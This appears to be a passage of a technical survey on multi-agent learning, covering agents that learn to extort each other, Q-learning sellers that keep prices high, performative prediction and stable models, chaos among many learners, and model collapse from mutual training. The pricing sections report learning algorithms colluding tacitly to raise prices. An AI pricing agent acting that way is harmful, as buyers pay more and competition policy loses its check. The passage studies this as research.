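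Agents can learn to shape each other even if nobody adds a term for it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a random fixed policy. It was not told which it faced, so it had to infer its opponent's policy during the game and adapt. Adapting left agents open to extortion, and a new agent trained against one whose weights were frozen learned to extort it. When two extortioners then trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained in the mixed pool learned to cooperate, but they ended up defecting if they trained only with another learner or were told the opponent's identity in advance. As with population-based training, the agents' behaviour depended on the training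 arrangement as well as the reward.

### Sellers that learn to charge more

These questions matter most to the public when the learners set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two Q-learners sell competing products. Each seller's reward is its own profit, and the state is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 prices to choose from, each seller has 225 states and 3,375 values to estimate, while its rival's learning keeps changing the environment. In period t, a seller picks a random price with probability e^(−βt). With β at 0.000004, as in the main experiment, this probability is 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million.

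Each unit costs 1 to supply. Seller 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25)],

and the same with the indices exchanged for seller 2. To compare outcomes, Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller after learning, π_N the profit under ordinary competition and π_M the profit if the two acted as one monopolist. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion.

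The average gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, each run 1,000 times. In the main experiment it was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 with three and 56 with four. The sellers were not told to collude and could communicate only through prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs, whose prices averaged about 1.775. The demand formula then gives the following profits and buyers' surplus (the value buyers receive beyond what they pay).

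| | Price | Profit of each seller | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.715 |
| Learned price | 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.445 |
| Monopoly | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.327 |

The learned price is 20 per cent above the competitive one. Together the sellers gain about 0.20 and the buyers lose about 0.27.

The sellers are rewarded for profit and earn more of it, which is what their owners want. The failure is for the buyers and the lawmakers who protect them, whose objective is the buyers' welfare, which is not part of the reward. Competition policy relies on rivals' pursuit of profit to keep prices low, so at the level of the market, profit-seeking is a proxy for the buyers' welfare. The proxy works only if the sellers undercut each other, and in these simulations learning together stopped them from doing so.

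### Do the sellers punish price cuts?

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts them. To look for such punishment, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished. The rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13 per cent, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the seller that cut its price first lost money overall.

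Three further findings supported their reading. Sellers with no memory, which cannot punish, made only modest gains. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, so that future punishment counted for little, the profit gain dropped to 16 per cent. After small cuts, both sellers went below the price the experimenters had imposed, which would be odd if the system were only returning to its resting point.

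Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced this pattern but doubt that it is punishment. When they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after an undercut. In 914 pairs, prices would have returned to the same resting pattern from any starting combination. A single-period undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best possible deviation, which takes the rival's reactions into account, raised profits by an average of 17.5 per cent. On this account, prices stay high because the sellers never discover that deviating would be profitable.

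That figure is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which about half of the main experiment's runs ended in mutual best responses and sellers fell short of their possible payoff by only 0.2 per cent on average. The two teams trained their sellers under somewhat different rules, and the audit includes only five pairs trained under the original study's rules. A pricing rule that punishes price rises as well as cuts is also possible in theory, though Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that nobody has documented one in human cartels.

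Both teams found that high prices depend on which sellers trained together. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with strangers, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent before the sellers relearned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with learning switched off, the price premium fell by 80 per cent. The cooks trained by self-play similarly developed habits specific to their training partners. These pricing results suggest that changing the pairings could disrupt high prices, but perhaps not for long if the sellers keep learning.

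### Training time, exploration and choice of algorithm

At typical settings, the sellers needed 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices change every hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits rise long before learning ends, that firms can train their software in simulation first, and that sellers matched with strangers settled again in less than a tenth of the original time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a faster learner, soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to generalise from one price to nearby ones. It could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years at hourly changes. In 36 per cent of cases, the learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a cut typically gained only hundredths of a per cent.

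Other critics blame poor exploration. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of collusion among language models, cites two papers showing that sellers can appear to collude because they have not explored enough. In a third paper, by Asker and colleagues, short-sighted sellers also worked out what every other price would have earned, and prices fell to the competitive level. The learning rule matters too. Baek and colleagues describe work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which slow learning links the two sellers' estimates and keeps prices high without any punishment, though other learning rates can remove the effect. The short-sighted Q-learner that kept cooperating with its past self made a similar mistake.

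The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. As Frick recounts, Assad and colleagues (2023) found that margins rose by almost a third when two nearby competitors both adopted pricing software, and did not change significantly when only one did. The rise took a couple of years, much less time than Q-learning needed in the simulations and about as long as human sellers have taken to coordinate. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so the data cannot show whether these programs learned to keep prices high or followed rules written by people.

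## Prediction that changes its own data, 2020 to 2026

A seller's price changes the sales figures from which the seller learns next. A forecast can also change the data its maker learns from, even if the maker only wants to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default and charges more interest if the estimate is high, which makes default more likely.

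Their framework starts with a single learner. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that appear while the bank uses the model with parameters θ. The rule D, which assigns a distribution to every model, is the distribution map. The bank usually does not know it, but can sample from D(θ) by putting θ into use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z, retraining means

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θₜ).

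Performative stability is the state in which a model is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. Performative optimality is a different condition. An optimal model minimises the performative risk,

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ),

in which θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the source of the data. Retraining adjusts only the first θ and takes the second as given.

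One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a biased coin, can also describe the bank. Suppose the bank lends to two equally large groups of borrowers and predicts a default rate of ½ + θ for the first and ½ − θ for the second. The actual rates are ½ + 0.2 + 0.2θ and ½ − 0.2 − 0.2θ, where the last term is the effect of the interest rate. Retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, so if θ starts at 0, it moves to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25.

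| Model | Predicted default, first group | Actual default, first group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, θ = 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Stable model, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model, θ = ⅓ | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions match the outcomes exactly, so the bank has no reason to change it. But the model causes five more defaults per hundred borrowers in the first group and five fewer in the second. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups. It still has the lowest error, because extreme predictions push the outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. It also causes more defaults in the first group than the stable model does.

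### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. The three symbols describe how a change in the model travels through the data and back:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when θ moves by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one has to shift probability to turn one into the other.
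- β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, changes when a data point moves by one unit.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of θ. With a large γ the loss is a steep bowl, and a small change of slope barely moves its lowest point.

If θ moves by one unit, the data therefore move by at most ε, the slope by at most εβ, and the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. Two models end up at most ρ = εβ/γ times as far apart after retraining as before, so ρ is an upper limit on the loop gain between a learner and its own data. Cutting the distance from the stable model to a thousandth takes at most 10 rounds of retraining if ρ is 0.5, 66 rounds if it is 0.9, and 688 if it is 0.99.

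The condition on ε fails whenever somebody acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo describe public schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is low. In Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. In an extreme version, a school forecasts a graduation rate θ between 0 and 1 and helps everyone if θ is at most ½. All pupils graduate with help, and none graduate without it. If the forecast is 0, the school helps everyone, everyone graduates, and retraining on that result changes the forecast to 1. The school then stops helping, nobody graduates, and retraining returns the forecast to 0. No single forecast is stable, so the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is as wrong as it can be in every round.

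If the data respond smoothly but strongly, a stable model does exist, but finding it may be impractical. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that the search is PPAD-hard as soon as ρ is slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists. Their argument hides another problem inside the distribution map. Take the loss ½‖θ − z‖², so that retraining sets θ equal to the data point z, and let the data respond by the rule

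z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where T is a continuous function and λ a small positive number. The model stays put exactly when θ = T(θ). Anyone who could find stable models quickly could therefore find the fixed points of T quickly, and these are very hard to find when there are many parameters. A small λ keeps ρ close to 1, although the search must then be correspondingly precise.

In the worst case, finding a stable model remains hard even if the data respond linearly, provided that the parameters must stay within limits. But with one parameter and a continuous response, it is easy to find a stable model by repeatedly halving the parameter's range.

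### A stable model can be the worst one

Retraining can also converge smoothly to the worst model available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with a short example that can be applied to a bus company. The company runs θ buses an hour, with θ at most 10, and attracts z = 0.8θ passengers. Its profit, in suitable units, is θz − θ²/2. Here β and γ are both 1, so ρ is 0.8 and retraining must converge. Each year the company assumes it will have as many passengers as last year and chooses the most profitable number of buses, which is θ = z.

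| Year | Buses | Profit the company expected | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 30.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 32.0 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 20.5 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 7.9 |

Each cut is expected to raise profit slightly above the previous year's, but it reduces profit by 36 per cent because passengers leave when buses do. The company approaches the stable point of no buses and no profit, which is the lowest profit possible because actual profit is 0.3θ². If the company could run more than 10 buses, the gap between the stable point and the best choice would grow without limit as the maximum number of buses rose.

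The company maximises a proxy, the profit it would make from last year's passengers. The proxy is accurate until the company acts on it, so this is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, which can occur with only one learner. In this example, retraining converges to a stable point that is the worst choice when the sensitivity is between ½ and 1, and the best choice when the response is weaker. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are close together if the response is weak and the loss does not change too quickly with the data.

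Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas sound right only among people who already share them. They propose that the learner first try different models to estimate the distribution map, then minimise the performative risk predicted from that estimate. For the bus company, a few months with more buses would reveal the factor 0.8. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) examines models whose predictions no efficient test can tell apart from the outcomes they bring about. Such models can be stable and still have the highest possible performative risk.

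### Several learners

Narang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium among learners that shape one another's data. At a performatively stable equilibrium, no learner can lower its loss on its current data by changing its model. At a Nash equilibrium, no learner can lower its loss by changing its model when the effect of that change on its data is included. The slope of learner i's loss with respect to its parameters θᵢ is Pᵢ + Qᵢ, where Pᵢ is the effect of changing θᵢ on fixed data and Qᵢ is the effect of the resulting change in the data. Naive retraining stops when every Pᵢ is zero, while learners that anticipate their own effect on the data stop when every Pᵢ + Qᵢ is zero.

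Narang and colleagues apply this to two ride-hailing platforms. In a version where each platform sets one price, the first charges x above a standard fare, the second charges y above it, and the first attracts z = 10 − x + ½y rides. The first platform's payoff is ½(xz − x²), where the x² term discourages extreme prices. The same formulas apply to the second platform with x and y exchanged.

| How the platforms choose | Price above the standard fare | Payoff of each |
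|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current demand | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Anticipate their own effect on demand | 2.86 | 8.16 |
| Choose jointly | 3.33 | 8.33 |

Platforms that retrain naively charge more than is in their own interest because they ignore the riders they drive away. Riders pay the least when platforms anticipate their effect on riders, because each platform still ignores the riders it takes from the other and so charges slightly less than would be best for them jointly.

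Narang and colleagues ran a larger simulation with records of Uber and Lyft rides in eleven parts of Boston. The platforms' total payoff was about 90 per cent of the best joint payoff at the Nash equilibrium and about 83 per cent at the stable equilibrium. These figures only illustrate the difference, because the researchers assumed, rather than measured, that a 50 per cent price rise would cut demand by 75 per cent. If one platform ignored all effects of prices on demand, the other earned more than it would have at the Nash equilibrium.

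For these platforms, Narang and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence if the square root of the sum of the squares of the learners' individual ratios εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ is below 1. This condition gets harder to meet as learners join. If each has a ratio of 0.4, well within the limit for a single learner, six of them give 0.98 and seven give 1.06. Seven learners may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

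This condition is hard to check in practice. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, note that companies do not know their distribution maps, and that the number of samples needed to estimate the earth mover's distance grows exponentially with the number of variables. They instead measure how much the average slope of each learner's loss changes from one round to the next, which the learners can observe. Their algorithm then adds enough curvature to the losses to make retraining converge. This addresses the instability directly, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra curvature can remove the equilibria that people wanted to find.

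### From eight learners to fourteen

In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied what happens beyond such limits. Several learners predict the same outcome y from measurements x, and the outcome moves against their predictions, much as a road fills up when several apps recommend it. In their model,

y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ) · x + noise,

where θ⁰ describes the outcome without any predictions and λᵢ is the influence of learner i. If the learners are hedge funds, λᵢ could be the capital of fund i. Only the weighted sum of the models affects the outcome. One learner with an influence of 14 therefore has the same effect as fourteen identical learners with an influence of 1 each.

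Their simulation has two measurements with variances 3 and 7, and θ⁰ is zero. Each learner puts a share p of its weight on the first measurement and the rest on the second. After each round it multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by

e^(−α(p − 0.7)), with α = 20η(1 + L),

where η is the learning rate and L the total influence. The learners are at rest at p = 0.7, which is both stable and optimal. A learner below 0.7 raises its weight and one above lowers it, so each correction points in the right direction. But all the learners correct the same error at once, and the size of the correction grows with L.

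Near 0.7, each round multiplies a deviation from that value by 1 − 0.21α. With η fixed at 0.05 and an influence of 1 for each learner, this factor is 0.58 for one learner, −0.89 for eight and −1.10 for nine. The table shows the weight on the first measurement when every learner starts at 20 per cent.

| Round | 2 learners | 8 learners | 14 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 53% | 96% | 100% |
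| 2 | 65% | 69% | 84% |
| 3 | 68% | 71% | 39% |
| 4 | 69% | 69% | 98% |
| 5 | 70% | 71% | 47% |
| 6 | 70% | 69% | 96% |
| 7 | 70% | 71% | 34% |

Eight learners still converge, but adding a ninth with the same rule and learning rate starts a permanent swing between about 57 and 83 per cent. With fourteen learners, Piliouras and Yu found irregular movement that did not settle, and the losses were just as irregular. Adding noise to the learners' estimates of the slope did not stop the irregular movement.

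They proved that for any fixed learning rate, a large enough total influence produces chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. The learners' models then become practically impossible to predict far ahead, even though the rule contains no randomness. The theorem covers models with two measurements, and its proof uses learners that all start from the same model.

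Piliouras and Yu also proved that, for a given set of learners and under mild technical conditions, sufficiently small learning rates prevent this and lead to the stable point. In the simulated case, η(1 + L) has to stay below about 0.48, so nine learners converge easily at a rate of 0.025. But a rate that one company has tested alone, or with eight competitors, can become too high when others enter the market. The failure comes from the coupling between learners, since they minimise the loss their designers care about, using its exact slope, and their stable point is optimal.

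Having more learners can also improve predictions if people choose between them. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, studied groups of users who move towards whichever service predicts best for them, while each service retrains on its current users. For example, if two equally large groups are best served by parameters of 0 and 10, a single service used by both settles at 5, with a squared error of 25 for everyone. Two services that start at 4 and 6 attract one group each, and retraining moves them to 0 and 10, where the error is zero.

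Dean and colleagues proved that when groups of users choose among learning services, every arrangement that recovers from small disturbances has each group using only one service. In their model, the groups can change which service they use but not how they behave. Piliouras and Yu's learners, by contrast, all influence the same outcome, so adding a learner increases the total influence on that outcome instead of drawing some users away from the other learners.

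### Regret and mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid limits on ρ, learning rates and the number of learners because they require only a mixture of models to be stable, not the latest model. They keep every model from the training run, and the mixture picks one at random for each prediction.

Their result depends on regret, the difference between a learner's total loss and the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight:

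Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ), with both sums over rounds 1 to T.

Both sums use the data that actually appeared, so the comparison doesn't account for how the data would have differed under another model. An algorithm is no-regret if Regret(T)/T shrinks to zero no matter how the data respond.

The school that retrains on the latest result lacks this property. Its forecasts are wrong by 1 in every round, while a constant forecast of ½ would have had a squared error of ¼ on the same results. Its regret therefore grows by ¾ every round. If the school instead fits its forecast to all past results, starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on.

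| Rounds | Regret per round, latest result only | Regret per round, all past results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

Farina and Perdomo proved that an equal mixture of the models θ₁ to θ_T is stable to within Regret(T)/T, on average over the random samples. This means that no fixed model would do better than the mixture by more than that amount on the data the mixture produces. Those data are an equal blend of D(θ₁) to D(θ_T), and the learner drew one sample from each of these during training. Sampling error averages out to zero, so the mixture's expected disadvantage against any fixed model equals the learner's average disadvantage during training, which is at most Regret(T)/T. The proof assumes nothing about the distribution map, so the map may jump at a cutoff or respond very strongly to changes in the model. The theorem also covers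 data that depend on the entire history of models, as when a listener's taste in music reflects years of recommendations.

The same proof works for several learners. If each one uses a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the history of their joint choices is an approximately stable mixture, and the learner with the most regret per round determines how close to stable it is. Game theorists have long known similar results, in which the history of play among no-regret players forms a weak kind of equilibrium.

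Reaching a stable mixture this way can be slow. For gradient descent on a convex loss with slopes of at most 1 and parameters at most 1 apart, the guaranteed tolerance after T rounds is 1.5/√T, so guaranteeing 0.01 takes 22,500 rounds. A large platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) designed a method for convex losses that needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to d · log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ the tolerance. They also proved that if ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in such a mixture is itself a single stable model. The school example shows why this needs a condition on ρ. The school's forecasts average about ½, but a constant forecast near ½ produces either all graduates or none, so retraining would immediately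 change it.

### Chaos and no regret together

One theorem guarantees stability for any number of learners, and another guarantees chaos when there are enough of them. The two are compatible because the first, the no-regret theorem, applies only to learners whose average regret shrinks to zero. The nine learners that swing between 57 and 83 per cent do not meet this condition. Each has an average loss of about 227 a round, while a model that always put 70 per cent of its weight on the first measurement would have averaged about 224 on the same data. Their regret therefore stays at about 3 a round, and the mixture of their models is not stable.

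The fixed learning rate causes the chaos. The guarantee for gradient descent assumes steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√t, which would eventually bring any fixed number of Piliouras and Yu's learners below the threshold for convergence. Chaos occurs only if the steps stay large relative to the learners' total influence. Many companies have a reason to keep them large, since a learner that barely updates adapts slowly when the world changes for other reasons.

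The two theorems also describe different things. Farina and Perdomo's theorem does not guarantee that successive models settle down, even when every learner's regret vanishes. Similarly, the frequencies of heads and tails settled in fictitious play, although the play itself never did. The guarantee for the mixture does not cover a company that deploys only its latest model.

Using the mixture also has drawbacks. A bank would quote different interest rates to identical applicants, depending on which model it drew. With several learners, the guarantee applies to their joint choices, so all of them would have to draw their models from the same past round. If each drew independently, they would produce combinations that never occurred in training. Competitors have little reason to coordinate their draws.

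### What the pupils get

The owner of a stable model, or a stable mixture, has no reason to retrain it on the data it produces. But stability is only weak evidence of how large the errors are, and no evidence that the people being predicted are well served. The choice among the school's options affects the pupils far more than the forecaster.

| Forecast | Squared error | Pupils who graduate | Stable? |
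|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | All | No |
| Always ½ | ¼ | All | No |
| Always 1 | 1 | None | No |
| Mixture from fitting all past results | About ¼ | About half | Yes, almost exactly |

The constant forecast of ½ is performatively optimal. Its error is nearly the same as the mixture's, but twice as many pupils graduate under it. However, a school that used this forecast would see every pupil graduate, conclude that ½ was too low, and raise the forecast above the cutoff, which would end the help. To keep every pupil graduating, the school would have to stop retraining or train on a different objective, such as the number of pupils who graduate.

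## Models trained on each other's outputs, 2023 to 2026

The school's forecasts changed how many pupils graduated, but the school still learned from results the pupils produced. Generative models, which write text or draw pictures, can also produce the training data themselves. People publish what these models write, developers collect it from the web, and later models train on it. Developers also deliberately train one model on another's output, usually to make a smaller, cheaper copy.

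### A model that learns from itself

The first studies followed a single line of models, each trained on the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Gal and colleagues, 2024) found that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects and that the rare parts of the original data disappear. The paper calls this model collapse, a term that now covers any growing error or loss of diversity in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk for enterprise AI?* describes one of the tests, in which a small language model, OPT-125M, trained on its own output until it answered a question about historical architecture with text about rabbits.

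Rare phrases are the first to disappear when models train on other models' outputs. Suppose a phrase appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and the next model trains on 1,000 sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the phrase, and a model that copies the frequencies in its data will then never write it. Later models cannot recover it, so the losses add up. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how language models that receive no real data end up giving all the probability to a single outcome. An outcome that starts at 30 per cent has a 30 per cent chance of being the one that remains.

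Developers often generate text at a lower temperature, a setting that makes likely words even likelier and so speeds up the loss of rarer ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds between two words are squared. If a word has one alternative and starts with a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, its chance falls to 1.2 per cent in the first generation and 0.015 per cent in the second, even with unlimited samples.

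These early experiments threw away the original data, which real developers have no reason to do. As Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) recount in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the error stays bounded if each generation adds its output to everything collected before. Take a model that estimates an average from n real samples and then adds n samples of its own in every generation. If σ² is the variance of a single sample, each batch has a sampling error with variance σ²/n. The kth batch makes up only 1/k of the total, so it moves the estimate by only 1/k of its error. The variance of the estimate is therefore

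(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times σ²/n. Later work found the same limit for a much wider range of models.

### Two models and an average

Suppose models A and B both estimate the average height of a population. Heights vary around the true average with a standard deviation σ, which both models know. Each model starts by averaging n real heights. In every later round, each invents n heights, using its current estimate as the average, and gives them to the other, which takes their average as its new estimate:

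new m_A = m_B + e_A, and new m_B = m_A + e_B.

The sampling errors e_A and e_B each have variance σ²/n. The loop gain is exactly 1, so old errors neither fade nor grow, and each round adds a new one. If V is the variance of either estimate around the truth, then

new V = V + σ²/n,

and after t rounds V has reached (t + 1)σ²/n. Apart from sampling error, every possible estimate is performatively stable, because the models' data always agree with whatever the models already believe.

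Now let a share p of each model's data consist of fresh measurements of real people. Only the remaining 1 − p carries the other model's error, so

new V = (1 − p)²V + σ²/n.

The variance stops growing when the two sides are equal, at

V = (σ²/n) / (1 − (1 − p)²).

When p is 0.1, this is about 5.3σ²/n. The table shows V in square centimetres for a standard deviation of 10 cm and 100 heights a round, so σ²/n is 1.

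| Round | No real heights | 1 real height in 100 | 10 real heights in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 101.0 | 43.7 | 5.3 |
| Limit | None | 50.3 | 5.3 |

After 100 rounds, the typical error is about 10 cm without real data and 2.3 cm when a tenth of the data is real. Using fresh measurements each round also reduces the error. If each model reused the same ten real heights, the variance would settle at about 9.8 instead of 5.3.

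The averaging is correct at every step, so this failure comes from coupled learning, not from a bad proxy. Each model also fits its latest data as well as before, so an engineer couldn't detect the failure from the training error alone and would have to measure real people.

Comparing the two models would not necessarily reveal the drift. If each takes half its training heights from its own outputs and half from the other's, their estimates typically stay within about 1.4 cm of each other, while the average of the two drifts, with a typical error of 7.1 cm after 100 rounds.

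The middle column helps reconcile two seemingly contradictory findings, one about whether error keeps growing and the other about whether it keeps shrinking. According to Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other AI tools*, researchers at King's College London and two other institutions found that one real data point was enough to prevent collapse in simple statistical models, however much synthetic data surrounded it. One real height per round also stops the growth here, but only at 50 times the variance of an ordinary sample. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt a model's improvement, but the remaining error can be very small. If a thousandth of all heights come from a source that is 10 cm too high, the average stays 0.01 cm too high no matter how many heights one adds.

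### Three language models share a pool

Vu and colleagues tested mutual training on three copies of OPT-350m, a language model from Meta with 350 million parameters. They gave each copy a private dataset: questions on physics, chemistry and biology for the first, school mathematics for the second and school science for the third. After each generation, every model completed prompts from its own dataset, and the completions went into a pool open to all three. Each model then trained on 12,500 examples, and the cycle ran for 15 generations.

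In the mixture, α is the share of new, model-written text. The rest is real data, and β is the share of it that is private.

| Source of a model's training data | Share |
|---|---|
| Its own private dataset | (1 − α)β |
| Public text (a collection of books) | (1 − α)(1 − β) |
| The pool written by all the models | α |

With α at zero, the models did not train on each other's outputs and did worse on each other's tasks. In one example, a model had a loss of around 3 on another model's task, while the model trained on that task had a loss of around 2. With α at 0.5, the first model's loss also fell to around 2. The losses evened out in this way at every value of β the researchers tried. Vu and colleagues call this homogenisation: the models became alike because each improved on the tasks where it had been weak.

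The heights show what α and β do. Suppose the average in model k's private data is r_k, the average of all the private datasets is r̄, and the public data have an average of r\*. Leaving out sampling error, model k settles at

m_k = (1 − β)r\* + β[(1 − α)r_k + αr̄].

Suppose two models have private averages of 160 and 180 cm, and β is 1, so neither uses public data. Without a pool they stay at those averages, and with α at 0.5 they move to 165 and 175. The pool halves both errors if the true average is 170 and one dataset has too many short people while the other has too many tall ones, but it makes both models worse if the datasets describe different populations. The formula fails when α is 1, because the models then train only on the pool and their common average can drift.

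Vu and colleagues proved a stronger version of the benefit for linear regression. A model whose dataset contains no mathematics starts with a bias that more of the same data would not remove. If the data meet suitable conditions and real data stay in the mixture, the biases of all the models shrink to zero. In a simulation with four models, small to moderate values of α gave better results than no exchange, especially when the models relied heavily on their private data.

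The experiment was small, and its conditions favored the models because each completion answered a prompt from a real dataset, so people had in effect chosen the topics. The researchers measured loss on test questions, not the variety of the models' writing. They also assumed that all new data are synthetic and that developers reuse only their original real data, whereas a web crawl also brings in new human text.

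### One unstable source can be enough

In Vu's experiment, every model learned from every other, but in practice developers choose their sources. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) worked out which patterns of choice are safe from collapse. They draw each model or source of natural data as a point, with an arrow from one point to another if the second trains on data from the first. A point with no incoming arrows never changes, so they count both natural data sources and frozen models as stable sources.

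By their definition, a model collapses if the ratio r(t)/r\*(t) has no upper bound as the rounds go on. Here r(t) is the model's expected squared error after round t, and r\*(t) is the error that the same training method would have reached with the same number of natural samples. The pair with 10 per cent real heights does not collapse, because its ratio never exceeds 5.3.

A learning model is "cut off" if no chain of arrows leads to it from any stable source. According to the theorem, a model collapses if it is cut off or a chain of arrows leads to it from a cut-off model. All other models keep a bounded ratio.

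The five-point example shows why the second condition is surprising. Models B, C and D learn only from each other, while model A learns from natural data and from D. B, C and D collapse because they get no natural data. A also collapses, whatever fixed share of its training data is natural, as long as that share is below 100 per cent. In studies of a single model, enough natural data usually prevents collapse because it corrects the model's output, which keeps the error in its synthetic data bounded. In the example, A's natural data never reaches D, so the error in the data A gets from D grows without limit.

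"Collapse" in the theorem refers to the ratio's limit, not to how fast the ratio approaches it. In the height example, the variance of the shared average of B, C and D grows by σ²/3n per round. If 90 per cent of A's data are real, a tenth of D's error carries over to A, and therefore a hundredth of its variance. A's variance then takes about 300 rounds to reach twice that of a model trained only on real data, which is about a century for a developer releasing three models a year.

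Wu and colleagues ran simulations in which the damage came much sooner. They compared two networks that differ by a single connection. In the first, a frozen model teaches the others, and all the ratios stayed below 5 over 50 rounds. In the second, that model also learns from one of the models it teaches, so the two form a closed loop. The ratios grew roughly linearly, and the largest passed 80. Image generators trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs showed the same pattern, with picture quality settling in the first network and continuing to worsen in the second.

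The proofs need several assumptions:

- All the models try to learn the same population, and they belong to standard statistical families, such as linear or logistic regression, that are able to describe it.
- The arrows never change, and each one carries at least some fixed share of the receiver's data in every round.
- Each round brings new, independent sampling errors, and a model retrains only on that round's data.
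- In the linear case, the sample size grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The guarantee against collapse also requires that the models would do about equally well on natural data.

The least realistic assumption in this setup is that nobody checks or filters the data. A developer who dropped a source once its quality fell would change which models train on which outputs.

The theorem fits the earlier results. Two models that only swap invented heights are both cut off from any stable source, so they collapse. Giving each a share of real heights adds an arrow from a stable source to both, and the variance stays bounded. Unless α is 1, Vu's models all keep real data, so none is cut off. Their gains do not conflict with the theorem either, because the two papers use different baselines. Vu and colleagues compare a model with its earlier self, which had seen only part of the subject.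 Wu and colleagues compare it with an ideal model that has the same amount of data from the whole population. A model can improve on its earlier self and still do worse than the ideal model.

Even the single model that keeps all its old data looks worse when compared with training on the same amount of real data. After 100 batches its variance is at most 1.64σ²/n, but 100 batches of real data would have reduced it to σ²/(100n). The ratio of the two is about 163 and rises with every batch, although the model's error barely changes.

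### Traits in lists of numbers

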